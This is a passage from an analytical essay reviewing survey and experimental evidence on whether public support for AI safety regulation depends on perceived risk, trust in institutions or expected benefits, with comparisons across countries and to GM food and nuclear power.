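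People who distrust companies therefore have a reason to want rules, while people who distrust government have a reason to doubt that rules will work. Trust in government also predicted support for bans, even though a ban leaves officials less to judge and so might be expected to appeal to people who distrust them.

The evidence is better for risk than for trust. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found the same link with perceived risk, but trust in technology firms and trust in government made no significant difference to how strongly people agreed that AI needs regulation. The two surveys asked about different things, which may explain why their results on trust conflict. People can easily agree that AI needs regulation without picturing who would regulate it, but it is harder to support a ban without picturing who would enforce it. Neither survey asked about a specific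 safety rule such as testing before release.

### How benefit can change perceived risk

Research on other technologies suggests that benefit matters even if people support rules only out of fear. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who judge a technology highly beneficial tend to judge it low in risk, and vice versa. They linked this pattern to people's overall evaluation of the technology.

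The pattern is odd because risk and benefit probably go together in the real world. Societies tend to prohibit things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain are mostly useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power will call it useful and safe without assessing each separately.

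They tested this by asking 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. Roughly half had only about five seconds per rating, which left little time for analysis. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, as one would expect if hurried people rely on a feeling about the item.

In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Those who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not argue for the technology's benefits. But the texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases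 and contrary to the prediction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by about 0.6 points, and reading about high risks lowered perceived benefit by about 1 point. But reading that benefits were low did not raise perceived risk. They caution that nobody has shown that feelings cause the pattern, and that people might just take "risky" to mean "bad".

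If AI works the same way, people would stop wanting safety rules at a lower level of gain. In the invented example, that level falls from 600 to 500 if every extra 100 of gain also reduces by 2 the harm people think the rule would prevent.

Efendic and colleagues' exception suggests that the effect may run only one way. Good news about benefits could calm people, while news that they will gain little might not frighten them. This fits better with the view that widely shared benefits weaken support for safety rules than with the view that support requires them. But the texts described benefits to society as a whole without specifying who would get them, so we can only guess how people would react to concentrated gains.

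### People who see both benefit and danger

Many people may see both large benefits and large risks in AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. They asked separate sets of questions about AI's perceived benefits and risks, because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". The benefit questions covered topics such as economic growth and crisis management, and the risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence.

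The study was about military AI, and people who saw AI as beneficial were much more likely to find its military uses appropriate. Surprisingly, people who saw AI as risky were also slightly more favorable, once the model accounted for perceived benefits and other attitudes. If calling AI risky were only a way of expressing dislike, they should have been less favorable. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and want their own side to have it for the same reason. Alternatively, people may rate AI as risky partly because they think it is important. The data don't show which explanation is right, and approving of military AI is different from wanting safety rules.

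The separate measures are still useful for studying support for rules. Someone who expects AI to bring both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe could give the same answer to Verasight's question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms as someone who expects neither. Yet only the first person has a strong reason to want careful testing.

### What support depended on in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* examines in more detail how these beliefs are related, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. About 90% of them wanted legal requirements for AI. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. This statistical model links answers that depend directly on each other and is used to calculate how changing one answer shifts the probabilities of the others.

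Believing that AI will make life easier explained 0.0% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements, and fear of AI becoming uncontrollable explained only 0.4%, so these results offer little support for the risk view. The model's probabilities imply that about 91% of the most fearful people wanted legal requirements, compared with about 88% of the least fearful. Because nearly everyone wanted them, there was little variation for fear or expected benefit to explain.

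The best predictor was what people thought of the European Union's proposed AI rules, which explained 32.9% of the variation. Among people who considered those rules too lax, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who considered them too strict. The overlap between the two questions makes this result less informative, since someone who dislikes the proposed rules for being strict is naturally more likely to want no rules. Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules. Voting intention explained another 13.4%, with support at 94% among people intending to vote for the left and 88% among those intending to vote for the right.

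Fear mattered much more to how strict people wanted the rules to be. It explained 87.7% of the variation in views of the EU proposal. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the proposal too lax, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. The belief that AI makes life easier explained 41.0% of the variation in fear. So perceived benefit may influence how strict people want rules to be through its effect on fear, even though it barely predicts whether they want rules at all.

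These are correlations from a single survey, and the researchers ruled out some directions of influence before fitting the model. The survey also had no question about trust, so it can test only the part of the view about risk.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food is the hardest historical case for the risk view. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued that experts had misdiagnosed European opposition to it. Most opponents saw no point in GM food, which made the size of the risk more or less irrelevant to them. The experts had found no special danger in GM food and thought its benefits were obvious, so they concluded that the public had misjudged the risks. The usual remedy was better information from trusted sources.

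The idea came partly from group discussions in ten countries, where people asked why anyone would modify food when there was already plenty of food in the shops. Gaskell and colleagues then sorted respondents to a 1999 survey of European countries by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed risks to future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of group who would encourage it |
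|---|---|---|
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefit, no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefit, risk | 62% | 17% |

People who saw both benefit and risk were about twice as likely to encourage GM food as people who saw neither. If fear were the main cause of opposition, those who saw neither should have been more favorable. But the 62% overstates how common outright skepticism was, because the table leaves out people who gave neutral or "don't know" answers.

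Perceived risk also made less difference to people who saw no benefit. Gaskell and colleagues took this as a sign that such people stop thinking about a product once they decide it is useless. A simpler explanation is that their views were already so negative that fear could not make them much worse. Gaskell and colleagues cautioned that they had devised their interpretation after seeing the data, and that people might simply weigh risk and benefit differently.

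*Mad cows, mad corn and mad communities* puts more weight on values, worldviews, trust and the kind of risk involved. Gaskell and colleagues' own data also showed that people with more trust in government, industry and shops were more likely to see benefits and less likely to see risks.

A harder objection is that campaigners may have frightened people first, and that this fear then stopped them from seeing benefits. Gaskell and colleagues conceded that this was possible, but pointed out that people found mobile phones useful enough to adopt them despite frequent health scares. They also acknowledged that the cases differ, because people choose whether to use a phone, while the labeling of GM food was in dispute.

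The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives strengthen the objection, because reading about high risks made people see less benefit. They give less support to Gaskell's suggestion, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, that the lack of consumer benefits "may even accentuate perceived risks". Efendic and colleagues found that telling people benefits were low did not make them see more risk.

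I think the GM case is better evidence about consent to a technology than about support for safety rules. The survey asked whether to encourage GM food, and someone who sees no use for a product may want it banned from sale however carefully a regulator has tested it. That supports the argument that people with nothing to gain from AI will lean toward bans. The survey also asked about benefits to "many people", which is closer to measuring shared benefit than most AI polls come. A person who disagreed may have thought that GM food helped nobody, or only farmers and seed companies.

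### Nuclear power

Nuclear power fits the risk view better. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power because public preferences about nuclear regulation have responded strongly to perceived risk and to major events. Everyone on the grid can use the electricity, but a widely shared benefit is easy to overlook until something goes wrong, as with vaccines.

Research on nuclear power also suggests how successful rules might lose support. In Finucane and colleagues' experiment, the text that made students see nuclear power as safer attributed its safety partly to heavy federal regulation, with inspectors at every plant. If AI regulators prevent accidents for long enough, people may come to think AI is safe and see less need for the regulators. They could instead credit the regulators and want to keep them, but the experiment didn't test this.

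### How to tell the three views apart

Researchers could test all three views in an experiment by describing the same AI system to all participants and asking them to choose between a testing law, a ban and no restriction. In the description, they would randomly vary whether the gains went to most households or a few companies, whether a similar system had recently caused a serious accident, and whether the regulator was independent of the industry.

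If support depends on risk and trust, the accident and the regulator should change people's choices, while how the gains are divided should make little difference. If support depends on shared benefit, concentrated gains should move people from the testing law to the ban. If benefit weakens support, widely shared gains should move them from the testing law to no restriction.

That last result could mean either that people had less reason to accept a delay or that they had come to see the system as less dangerous. To tell which, the researchers would need to ask respondents how dangerous the system seemed and give some of them a specific estimate of the danger. If shared gains reduced support even among people who accepted the same estimate, perceived risk could not fully explain the result.

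Scandals could test this view outside the laboratory. Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that a scandal at an AI company should increase support for restrictions and a scandal at the regulator should reduce it, even if nobody's share of AI's benefits has changed.

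## Do people who expect to gain from AI want fewer rules?

People who are optimistic about AI want less regulation than pessimists do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found this in a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It asked them what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 10 years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

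| Expected impact on the US | People in group | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The share wanting more regulation was 40 points higher among the strongest pessimists than among the strongest optimists. Only 84 people expected a very positive impact, so the share of them wanting more regulation, 43%, has a margin of error of about 14 points, but a 40-point gap is far too large to be chance.

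More than half of the gap is between people who expected a somewhat negative impact and those who expected an even mix. Whether people expect AI to do more harm than good therefore seems to matter more than how much good they expect. This fits the view that support for rules depends mainly on perceived risk.

Optimists rarely wanted less regulation. Only 4% of the strongest optimists said the government had done too much, while ten times as many said it had done too little. Most of the rest were content with things as they were, at a time when the United States had no general federal law on AI safety.

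The survey can't show that optimism caused these differences. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect a positive impact (23% against 12%) and less likely to say the government had done too little (53% against 77%), so party explains some of the differences. But it can't easily explain all of them, because even if every optimist were a Republican and every pessimist a Democrat, party alone would produce a gap of only 24 points between optimists and pessimists.

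Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who thinks the government is neglecting AI has good reason to expect AI to turn out badly. If many people reason like this, stronger rules might make the public more optimistic.

### People who expect to gain personally

The Annenberg question was about the country, but Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February how they expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one. Annenberg's results for the country were gloomier, at 17% positive and 42% negative, although the two surveys asked about different periods.

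Pew also found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Even if everyone in that 2% expected to gain personally, they would make up only about one in ten of the people who expected to gain. So people who expect to gain from AI rarely think it is advancing too slowly, though they may still oppose particular rules, which the question did not cover.

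Frequent use of AI is another rough sign of personal benefit, since people tend to keep using tools that help them. The August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a repeat of the survey in June and July with 1,320 people, most of whom had also answered in the spring. It compares people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month with people who had not used it. Among the heavy users, 29% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of non-users. But 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, only slightly below the 71% of non-users who said so. Non-users were also more likely than heavy users to say the government had done too much (13% against 6%).

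People who use AI heavily don't necessarily expect to gain from it. In the spring survey, about 42% of employed heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with about 46% of employed non-users. A programmer may use AI all day because her employer expects it and still fear that it will replace her. The small gap between users and non-users is therefore weaker evidence about personal benefit than it first appears.

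A Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults in June 2026 also found support for regulation among AI enthusiasts. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reported that more than 73% of respondents wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. People with the most positive views of AI also wanted this. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said he was surprised that "daily users of AI, and people who view AI positively, also want regulation".

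AI enthusiasts give up very little by supporting a right to speak to a person, because anyone who prefers the machine can still use it. A safety rule that delays a new model would be a harder test of their support. But enthusiasts share some of the fear behind such rules. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026, as did 48% of daily users.

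Heavy AI users may differ more from other people over who should make the rules. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% were unsure. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. People who trust the chief executive more might accept a testing requirement but object to a government regulator that could block a model.

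This result warrants caution. The network presented it at its annual gala, which is sponsored by AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft. Its heaviest users also look unusual, since two-thirds of them supported a local AI data center, compared with 17% of Annenberg's broader group of heavy users.

### Telling people that AI will be good for the economy

Experiments can test whether optimism itself lowers support for rules. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing.

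The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined both predictions and both promises. Everyone then answered the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?"

In the control group, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, so bad news had about two and a half times the effect of good news. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, so telling people about benefits alongside harms did not cancel out the effect of the harms.

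The optimistic statement made people keener to keep politicians out only if they had been pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, not if they were already optimistic.

"Intervene" is ambiguous. Someone persuaded by the optimistic statement might want politicians to intervene by subsidizing AI, so the 2.6-point drop could understate the fall in demand for restrictions. But the answers on specific policies suggest that the optimistic statement made people want more help for AI without making them want less control over it. People could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. The optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits and subsidies by 3.3 points. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, which meant stronger regulation or breaking them up. That increase was only borderline statistically significant, but there was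 no sign of a fall.

The statements had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. The experiment therefore tested beliefs about benefits to society much more than beliefs about personal gain.

### Whether good news makes people less willing to act

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. Of the whole group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

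Reading the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign any petition by 3 points, mainly because fewer people were willing to sign the pessimistic petition. The balanced statement lowered it by 3.5 points, mainly because fewer were willing to sign the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement made people more worried about AI and raised demand for intervention the most, but it had no significant effect on signing.

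If good news about AI barely changes opinion but makes worried people less active, organized companies could find it easier to defeat a popular safety rule. The evidence for this is thin because about 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one on the website. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

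The effects on opinion also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, policy preferences no longer differed between people who had read different statements. Reading one short statement is a much weaker influence than years of higher pay or better medical care, so this result is weak evidence about how long real benefits would affect opinion.

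### Telling people that AI will help the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a different societal benefit with 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI could reduce energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Another read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. A control group read neither.

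Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages reduced support, but the 4.2-point drop was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A version of the positive text that cited a news article lowered support by 6.0 points, which was significant, but the effect of the version that cited a scientific study was not.

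The texts changed beliefs much more than they changed support for rules. The positive text made people about 20.5 points more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, on another scale from −100 to 100, so each 5-point gain in optimism went with a drop of about 1 point in support for regulation. At that rate, optimism would have to rise by about 200 points, the full length of the scale, to eliminate the control group's average support. This is a crude extrapolation from an uncertain estimate, but it suggests that even very persuasive good news would leave most of the support in place.

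The positive text also raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times as much as it lowered support for regulation. Some of this difference is because the text and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. Still, Battiston and colleagues found a similar pattern with tax credits.

Someone who learns that AI saves energy has less reason to want limits on its emissions, but no less reason to want a rule that stops it from helping people build weapons. If even a directly relevant benefit reduces support this little, an unrelated benefit might reduce it less, unless good news about one aspect of AI improves people's general feeling about it, as happened with nuclear power in Finucane and colleagues' experiment. Brodeur and colleagues found little sign of this. Their positive text did not significantly change what people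 expected AI to do for their own lives, their work or humanity, whereas the negative text made people more pessimistic about humanity's prospects.

### Letting people use AI

Using AI may persuade people more than reading about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, they told about half to do three office tasks with ChatGPT and the rest to do them without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text.

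People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some forms of it. This is the best experimental evidence that personal benefit weakens support for rules. The effect is around three times as large as that of Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement, though the comparison is loose because the questions differed.

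Perceived benefit and perceived danger changed together, however, so the experiment can't show which of them affected support for limits. Someone who spends an hour drafting emails with AI might conclude that it is useful, or that it is too clumsy to threaten humanity. People who used the 2023 version of ChatGPT could reasonably have drawn the second conclusion, but users of today's models might not.

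Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, studied whether the prospect of losing out makes people want more regulation. They gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs, and expected the news to raise support for regulation most among people who did that type of work. The effects were modest on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected way.

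Self-interest might therefore matter more as people learn what AI will do to their jobs. Battiston and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their messages had similar effects on people who knew more about AI and people who knew less. But those messages described the whole economy, and knowledge may matter mainly when people have to work out how a change will affect them personally.

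### Whether people who gain will support sharing

People who gain from AI will also vote on the taxes and spending that may be needed to share its benefits widely. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) argues that many workers in jobs highly exposed to AI expect it to make them more productive and better paid. If they expect their income to rise without much greater risk of unemployment, they have less reason to want the government to redistribute money. Using surveys and experiments in Western Europe, Lall found that workers in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right.

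Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about winners in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*. They asked British workers directly what they expected, and 10% thought they would gain from AI at work while 24% thought they would lose. The two groups supported redistribution about equally, but they differed on investment in education and training, and on immigration.

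The different measures may explain some of the conflict. Lall sorted people by occupation, but two accountants with the same exposure to AI can have opposite expectations. Green and colleagues found that occupation only partly predicted expectations, and that education, gender, age and employment sector also mattered. Workers in exposed occupations might also oppose redistribution for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their current pay, but this explanation is less complete because Lall used experimental data.

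Haslberger and colleagues found the opposite of Lall's result. After using ChatGPT, people became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left. The evidence that they also became more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was weaker. They did not think their own jobs were at greater risk, so the researchers suggest that participants expected to gain but worried about other people.

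These findings concern redistribution and training, so they can't show what people who gain from AI think of safety rules, but they do bear on whether sharing the gains is politically feasible. In a country where only some workers gain, those workers could oppose the taxes needed to spread the gains further, if Lall is right. If Haslberger and colleagues are right, the same workers could support sharing while wanting fewer limits on AI.

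### Whether optimism reverses support or only reduces it

The Annenberg results allow a rough estimate of how far support could fall, assuming the whole difference between optimists' and pessimists' answers comes from what they expect of AI. If everyone who expected a negative impact came to expect an even mix, and answered as people who expect an even mix do now, the share saying the government had done too little would fall from 65% to about 55%. If everyone expected a very positive impact, it would fall to 43%.

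Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of optimism, because party and other differences explain part of the gap. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only from about 64% to 61%, but large, visible benefits would probably have a bigger effect than a single statement. The true effect is likely between these estimates.

Support also depends on the type of rule. *Understanding support for AI regulation* found that among respondents to the German survey who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support for legal requirements depended more on their assessment of the specific policy than on ideology. Such people might accept a short test before release but reject a long approval process, and questions about "regulation" in general can't show this difference.

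Optimism could still deprive new rules of majority support. If everyone were a strong optimist, 43% would want more regulation, 53% would be satisfied with what exists and 4% would want less. A proposed testing law might fail in such a country. But if the law were already in force, people satisfied with existing regulation might want to keep it. Optimism would then be a greater obstacle to passing safety rules than to keeping them, as long as people still saw the benefits after the rules took effect.

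## Do countries that see more benefit in AI want looser rules?

In countries where more people think AI does more good than harm, more people are content with existing rules, and the public's preference for safety over innovation is weaker. But in almost all of these countries, most people say AI needs regulation.

In the broadest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 42% thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 32% thought the opposite. The share who saw more benefit than risk ranged from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria, with China at 69%.

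Overall, 70% of respondents agreed that AI regulation is needed. India was the only country without a majority, at 48%. Elsewhere, agreement ranged from 57% in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to 86% in Finland. The results from these three countries fit the idea that optimism weakens demand for rules, because 55% of Indians and 53% of people in the UAE saw more benefit than risk in AI, compared with 32% of Finns.

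Nigeria and China, the two most optimistic countries, fit this pattern less well. At least 57% of respondents in each said regulation is needed. So at least 31% of respondents in Nigeria and 26% in China must have both wanted regulation and thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Satisfaction with existing rules

In countries where more people see more benefit than risk in AI, more people also tend to think existing rules are adequate. The share who considered the rules adequate was 73% in India, 70% in Nigeria and 69% in China, but 29% in the United States and 23% in Finland. Across all 47 countries, the correlation between the two shares is about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It is still about 0.77 without the six countries most satisfied with existing rules, so those countries alone don't explain it.

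Part of the link comes from how the survey measured adequacy. The measure combined four statements, one of which was that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with AI. People who like AI are likely to feel comfortable with it regardless of the law. Also, 83% of respondents didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their country, so most were judging rules they didn't know about.

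In emerging economies, 38% of respondents said there is already too much regulation of AI, compared with 20% in advanced economies. Most respondents in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE held this view. It was not the majority view in Nigeria or China, although both were more optimistic about AI than any of those four countries.

In the UAE, some people must have said both that regulation is needed and that there is too much of it. Those answers are consistent if they want a few good rules in place of many bad ones. They could also be people who tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers, which would make these results less reliable.

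Satisfaction may also lead to optimism, because people who think the government has AI under control have less reason to worry about its risks. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of why people trust AI, confidence in safeguards and institutions was much more strongly linked to trust (0.62) than expected benefits (0.23) or perceived risks (−0.08) were. The model assumes that confidence leads to trust, which a survey can't prove. If that assumption is right, good rules help make the public optimistic, and some of the optimism in these countries depends on people believing that rules exist.

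### When optimism changes

Following the same countries over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries, such as India and Finland. Gillespie and colleagues have data for 17 countries from both 2022 and 2024. Across these countries, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41%, with the largest drops in Brazil (71% to 44%) and India (72% to 55%). The share who said regulation is needed was 71% in both years.

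Demand for rules didn't rise as optimism fell, as it should have if optimism were holding demand down. But decreases in some countries could have offset increases in others. People may also have responded by wanting stricter rules, which a question about whether regulation is needed wouldn't measure.

By contrast, the share of people surveyed by the polling company Ipsos who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Between 2022 and 2025, it rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France.

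These results may be compatible, because Ipsos asked about products and services, which people can find useful while still worrying about AI's risks. In Germany, where Ipsos found the 12-point rise, Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people concerned about AI's risks grew from 65% to 79% between 2022 and 2024. The share who considered existing rules adequate fell from 41% to 31%. So Germans seem to have become more positive about AI products and less satisfied with the rules at about the same time.

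### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment tests priorities better than general agreement that AI needs regulation does. Overall, respondents preferred safety over innovation by 12 points, but the gap varied widely among the seven countries. The table shows each country's results alongside Gillespie and colleagues' findings, which are about a year older.

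| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | Existing rules adequate | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | 69% | 5.59 | 1 point |
| India | 55% | 73% | 4.77 | 3 points |
| South Africa | 51% | 52% | 5.07 | 14 points |
| Brazil | 44% | 54% | 5.28 | 9 points |
| Germany | 37% | 33% | 5.30 | 21 points |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 33% | 5.54 | 22 points |
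| United States | 35% | 29% | 5.40 | 17 points |

The preference for safety is much weaker in the more optimistic countries, with a correlation of about −0.88. Agreement that AI requires regulation is almost unrelated to optimism (about −0.1). Seven countries are too few for precise figures, but the difference between the two correlations is large. It suggests that people in optimistic countries accept regulation as readily as others and differ mainly in what they want it to achieve.

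When the two proposals had different aims, British respondents chose the one aimed at safety roughly 70% of the time, while Chinese respondents did so only about 51% of the time. Respondents in no country preferred innovation, but the Chinese and Indian preferences for safety fall just short of statistical significance when Lundgren and Tallberg weight the samples to match each country's population. Both preferences are significant without the weights.

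Overall, people preferred safety by about 12 points for AI in the workplace and in policing, and 14 points for AI in warfare. In all three areas, this preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them badly than among those who expected it to affect them well. Optimists in the United States also want less regulation than pessimists, so personal expectations matter both there and elsewhere.

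Optimism can't be the whole explanation, though, because South Africans were nearly as optimistic as Indians but had a much stronger preference for safety. Satisfaction with existing rules is related to the preference for safety at least as closely as optimism is, so people in China and India may give safety less priority because they think existing rules already keep AI safe.

### Why China ranks both first and last

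Respondents in China agreed most strongly, on average, that AI requires regulation, but they had the weakest preference for safety. Both can be true because, in the experiment, a proposal to strengthen innovation was also a form of regulation. Someone who wants the state to direct AI development can strongly agree that AI requires regulation without caring much whether a rule favors safety.

The other features of the proposals support this reading. Chinese respondents chose rules written by government 10 points more often than rules written by technology firms, the largest such preference in the seven countries. They also preferred national rules to international ones by 4 points. Who wrote the rules affected their choices about eight times as much as the rules' purpose did.

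China's first place is also weaker evidence of strong support than it seems. Chinese answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.00 on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 elsewhere. That suggests many people agreed moderately and few objected. Chinese respondents also rated every type of proposal higher than people in other countries did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a difference in how people use rating scales.

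Income played a part too, because support for regulation rose with income and only 11% of the Chinese sample were in the lowest income group, compared with 54% of the British sample. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for income, age, education and several attitudes, Chinese support was about 0.3 points lower than British support.

Chinese respondents may also have answered cautiously. Agreeing that AI requires regulation fits their government's policy, whereas choosing protection from "AI harms" could imply that the government has allowed harm. The survey can't show how many people reasoned this way.

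India's answers varied more than any other country's, so its low average, near the middle of the scale, probably reflects a divided public, with many people who strongly want regulation and many who don't.

### The gap between elites and others

Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group of 1,632 well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers with 6,446 people who had none of these characteristics. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

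This could mean that people who gain most from AI care less about safety, but the mix of countries may explain part of the gap. In the survey, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. The elite group therefore probably had a disproportionate share of people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. China also had the strongest preference for government, so a group with many Chinese members would differ from the rest in both ways Lundgren and Tallberg found. Their description of this comparison doesn't mention adjusting for country.

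The same problem could explain a conflict between the two surveys. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 54% of high earners thought AI regulation was needed, compared with 72% to 75% of people on middle and low incomes. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support rose with income, but they compared people within the same country. If high earners in the 47-country survey came disproportionately from places like India, they could look less supportive as a group even if they were more supportive than other people in their countries.

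In an invented example, 50% of high earners and 45% of others want regulation in country A, while in country B the figures are 85% and 80%. High earners are more supportive in both countries. But if 80% of all high earners live in A and 80% of everyone else lives in B, then across both countries 57% of high earners and 73% of others want regulation.

### Income, political systems and trust

People in poorer countries may give more weight to economic growth when they judge AI, which Lundgren and Tallberg suggest could explain the weak preference for safety in China and India. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries where people are most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tend to be those where people most expect it to help the economy.

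National income only partly explains these differences. The World Bank places China, Brazil and South Africa in the same income category, but the preference for safety was 1 point in China, 9 in Brazil and 14 in South Africa.

Political systems match the results better. Under the classification Lundgren and Tallberg use, the preference for safety was 1 point in China (a closed autocracy), 3 points in India (an electoral autocracy), 9 points in Brazil (an electoral democracy), and between 14 and 22 points in the four liberal democracies. One possible reason is that people in democracies hear more public criticism of AI companies and regulators. But the more democratic countries in this small group also tend to be richer and less optimistic about AI, so the experiment can't separate the effects of democracy, wealth and optimism.

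Trust in government to regulate AI varies even more. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively in 2025, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share of any country.

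Americans still favor safety rules despite their low trust in government. They preferred safety to innovation by 17 points and government rules to company rules by 3. Indians trusted their government far more and were less likely to say that AI needs regulation. Bullock and colleagues found roughly the reverse among individual Americans. Those who trusted the government were more likely to support restrictions. Trust may make people more willing to give a regulator new powers but less worried that it needs them.

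Norway and Japan show how trust in government could matter separately from optimism about AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 45% of Norwegians and 41% of Japanese respondents saw more benefit than risk in AI, but 51% of Norwegians considered existing rules adequate, compared with 23% of Japanese respondents. Most Norwegians trusted their government to use AI in the public interest, whereas only 32% of Japanese respondents in the Ipsos survey trusted theirs to regulate it responsibly. Norway also shows that people in a rich democracy can be fairly satisfied with AI rules.

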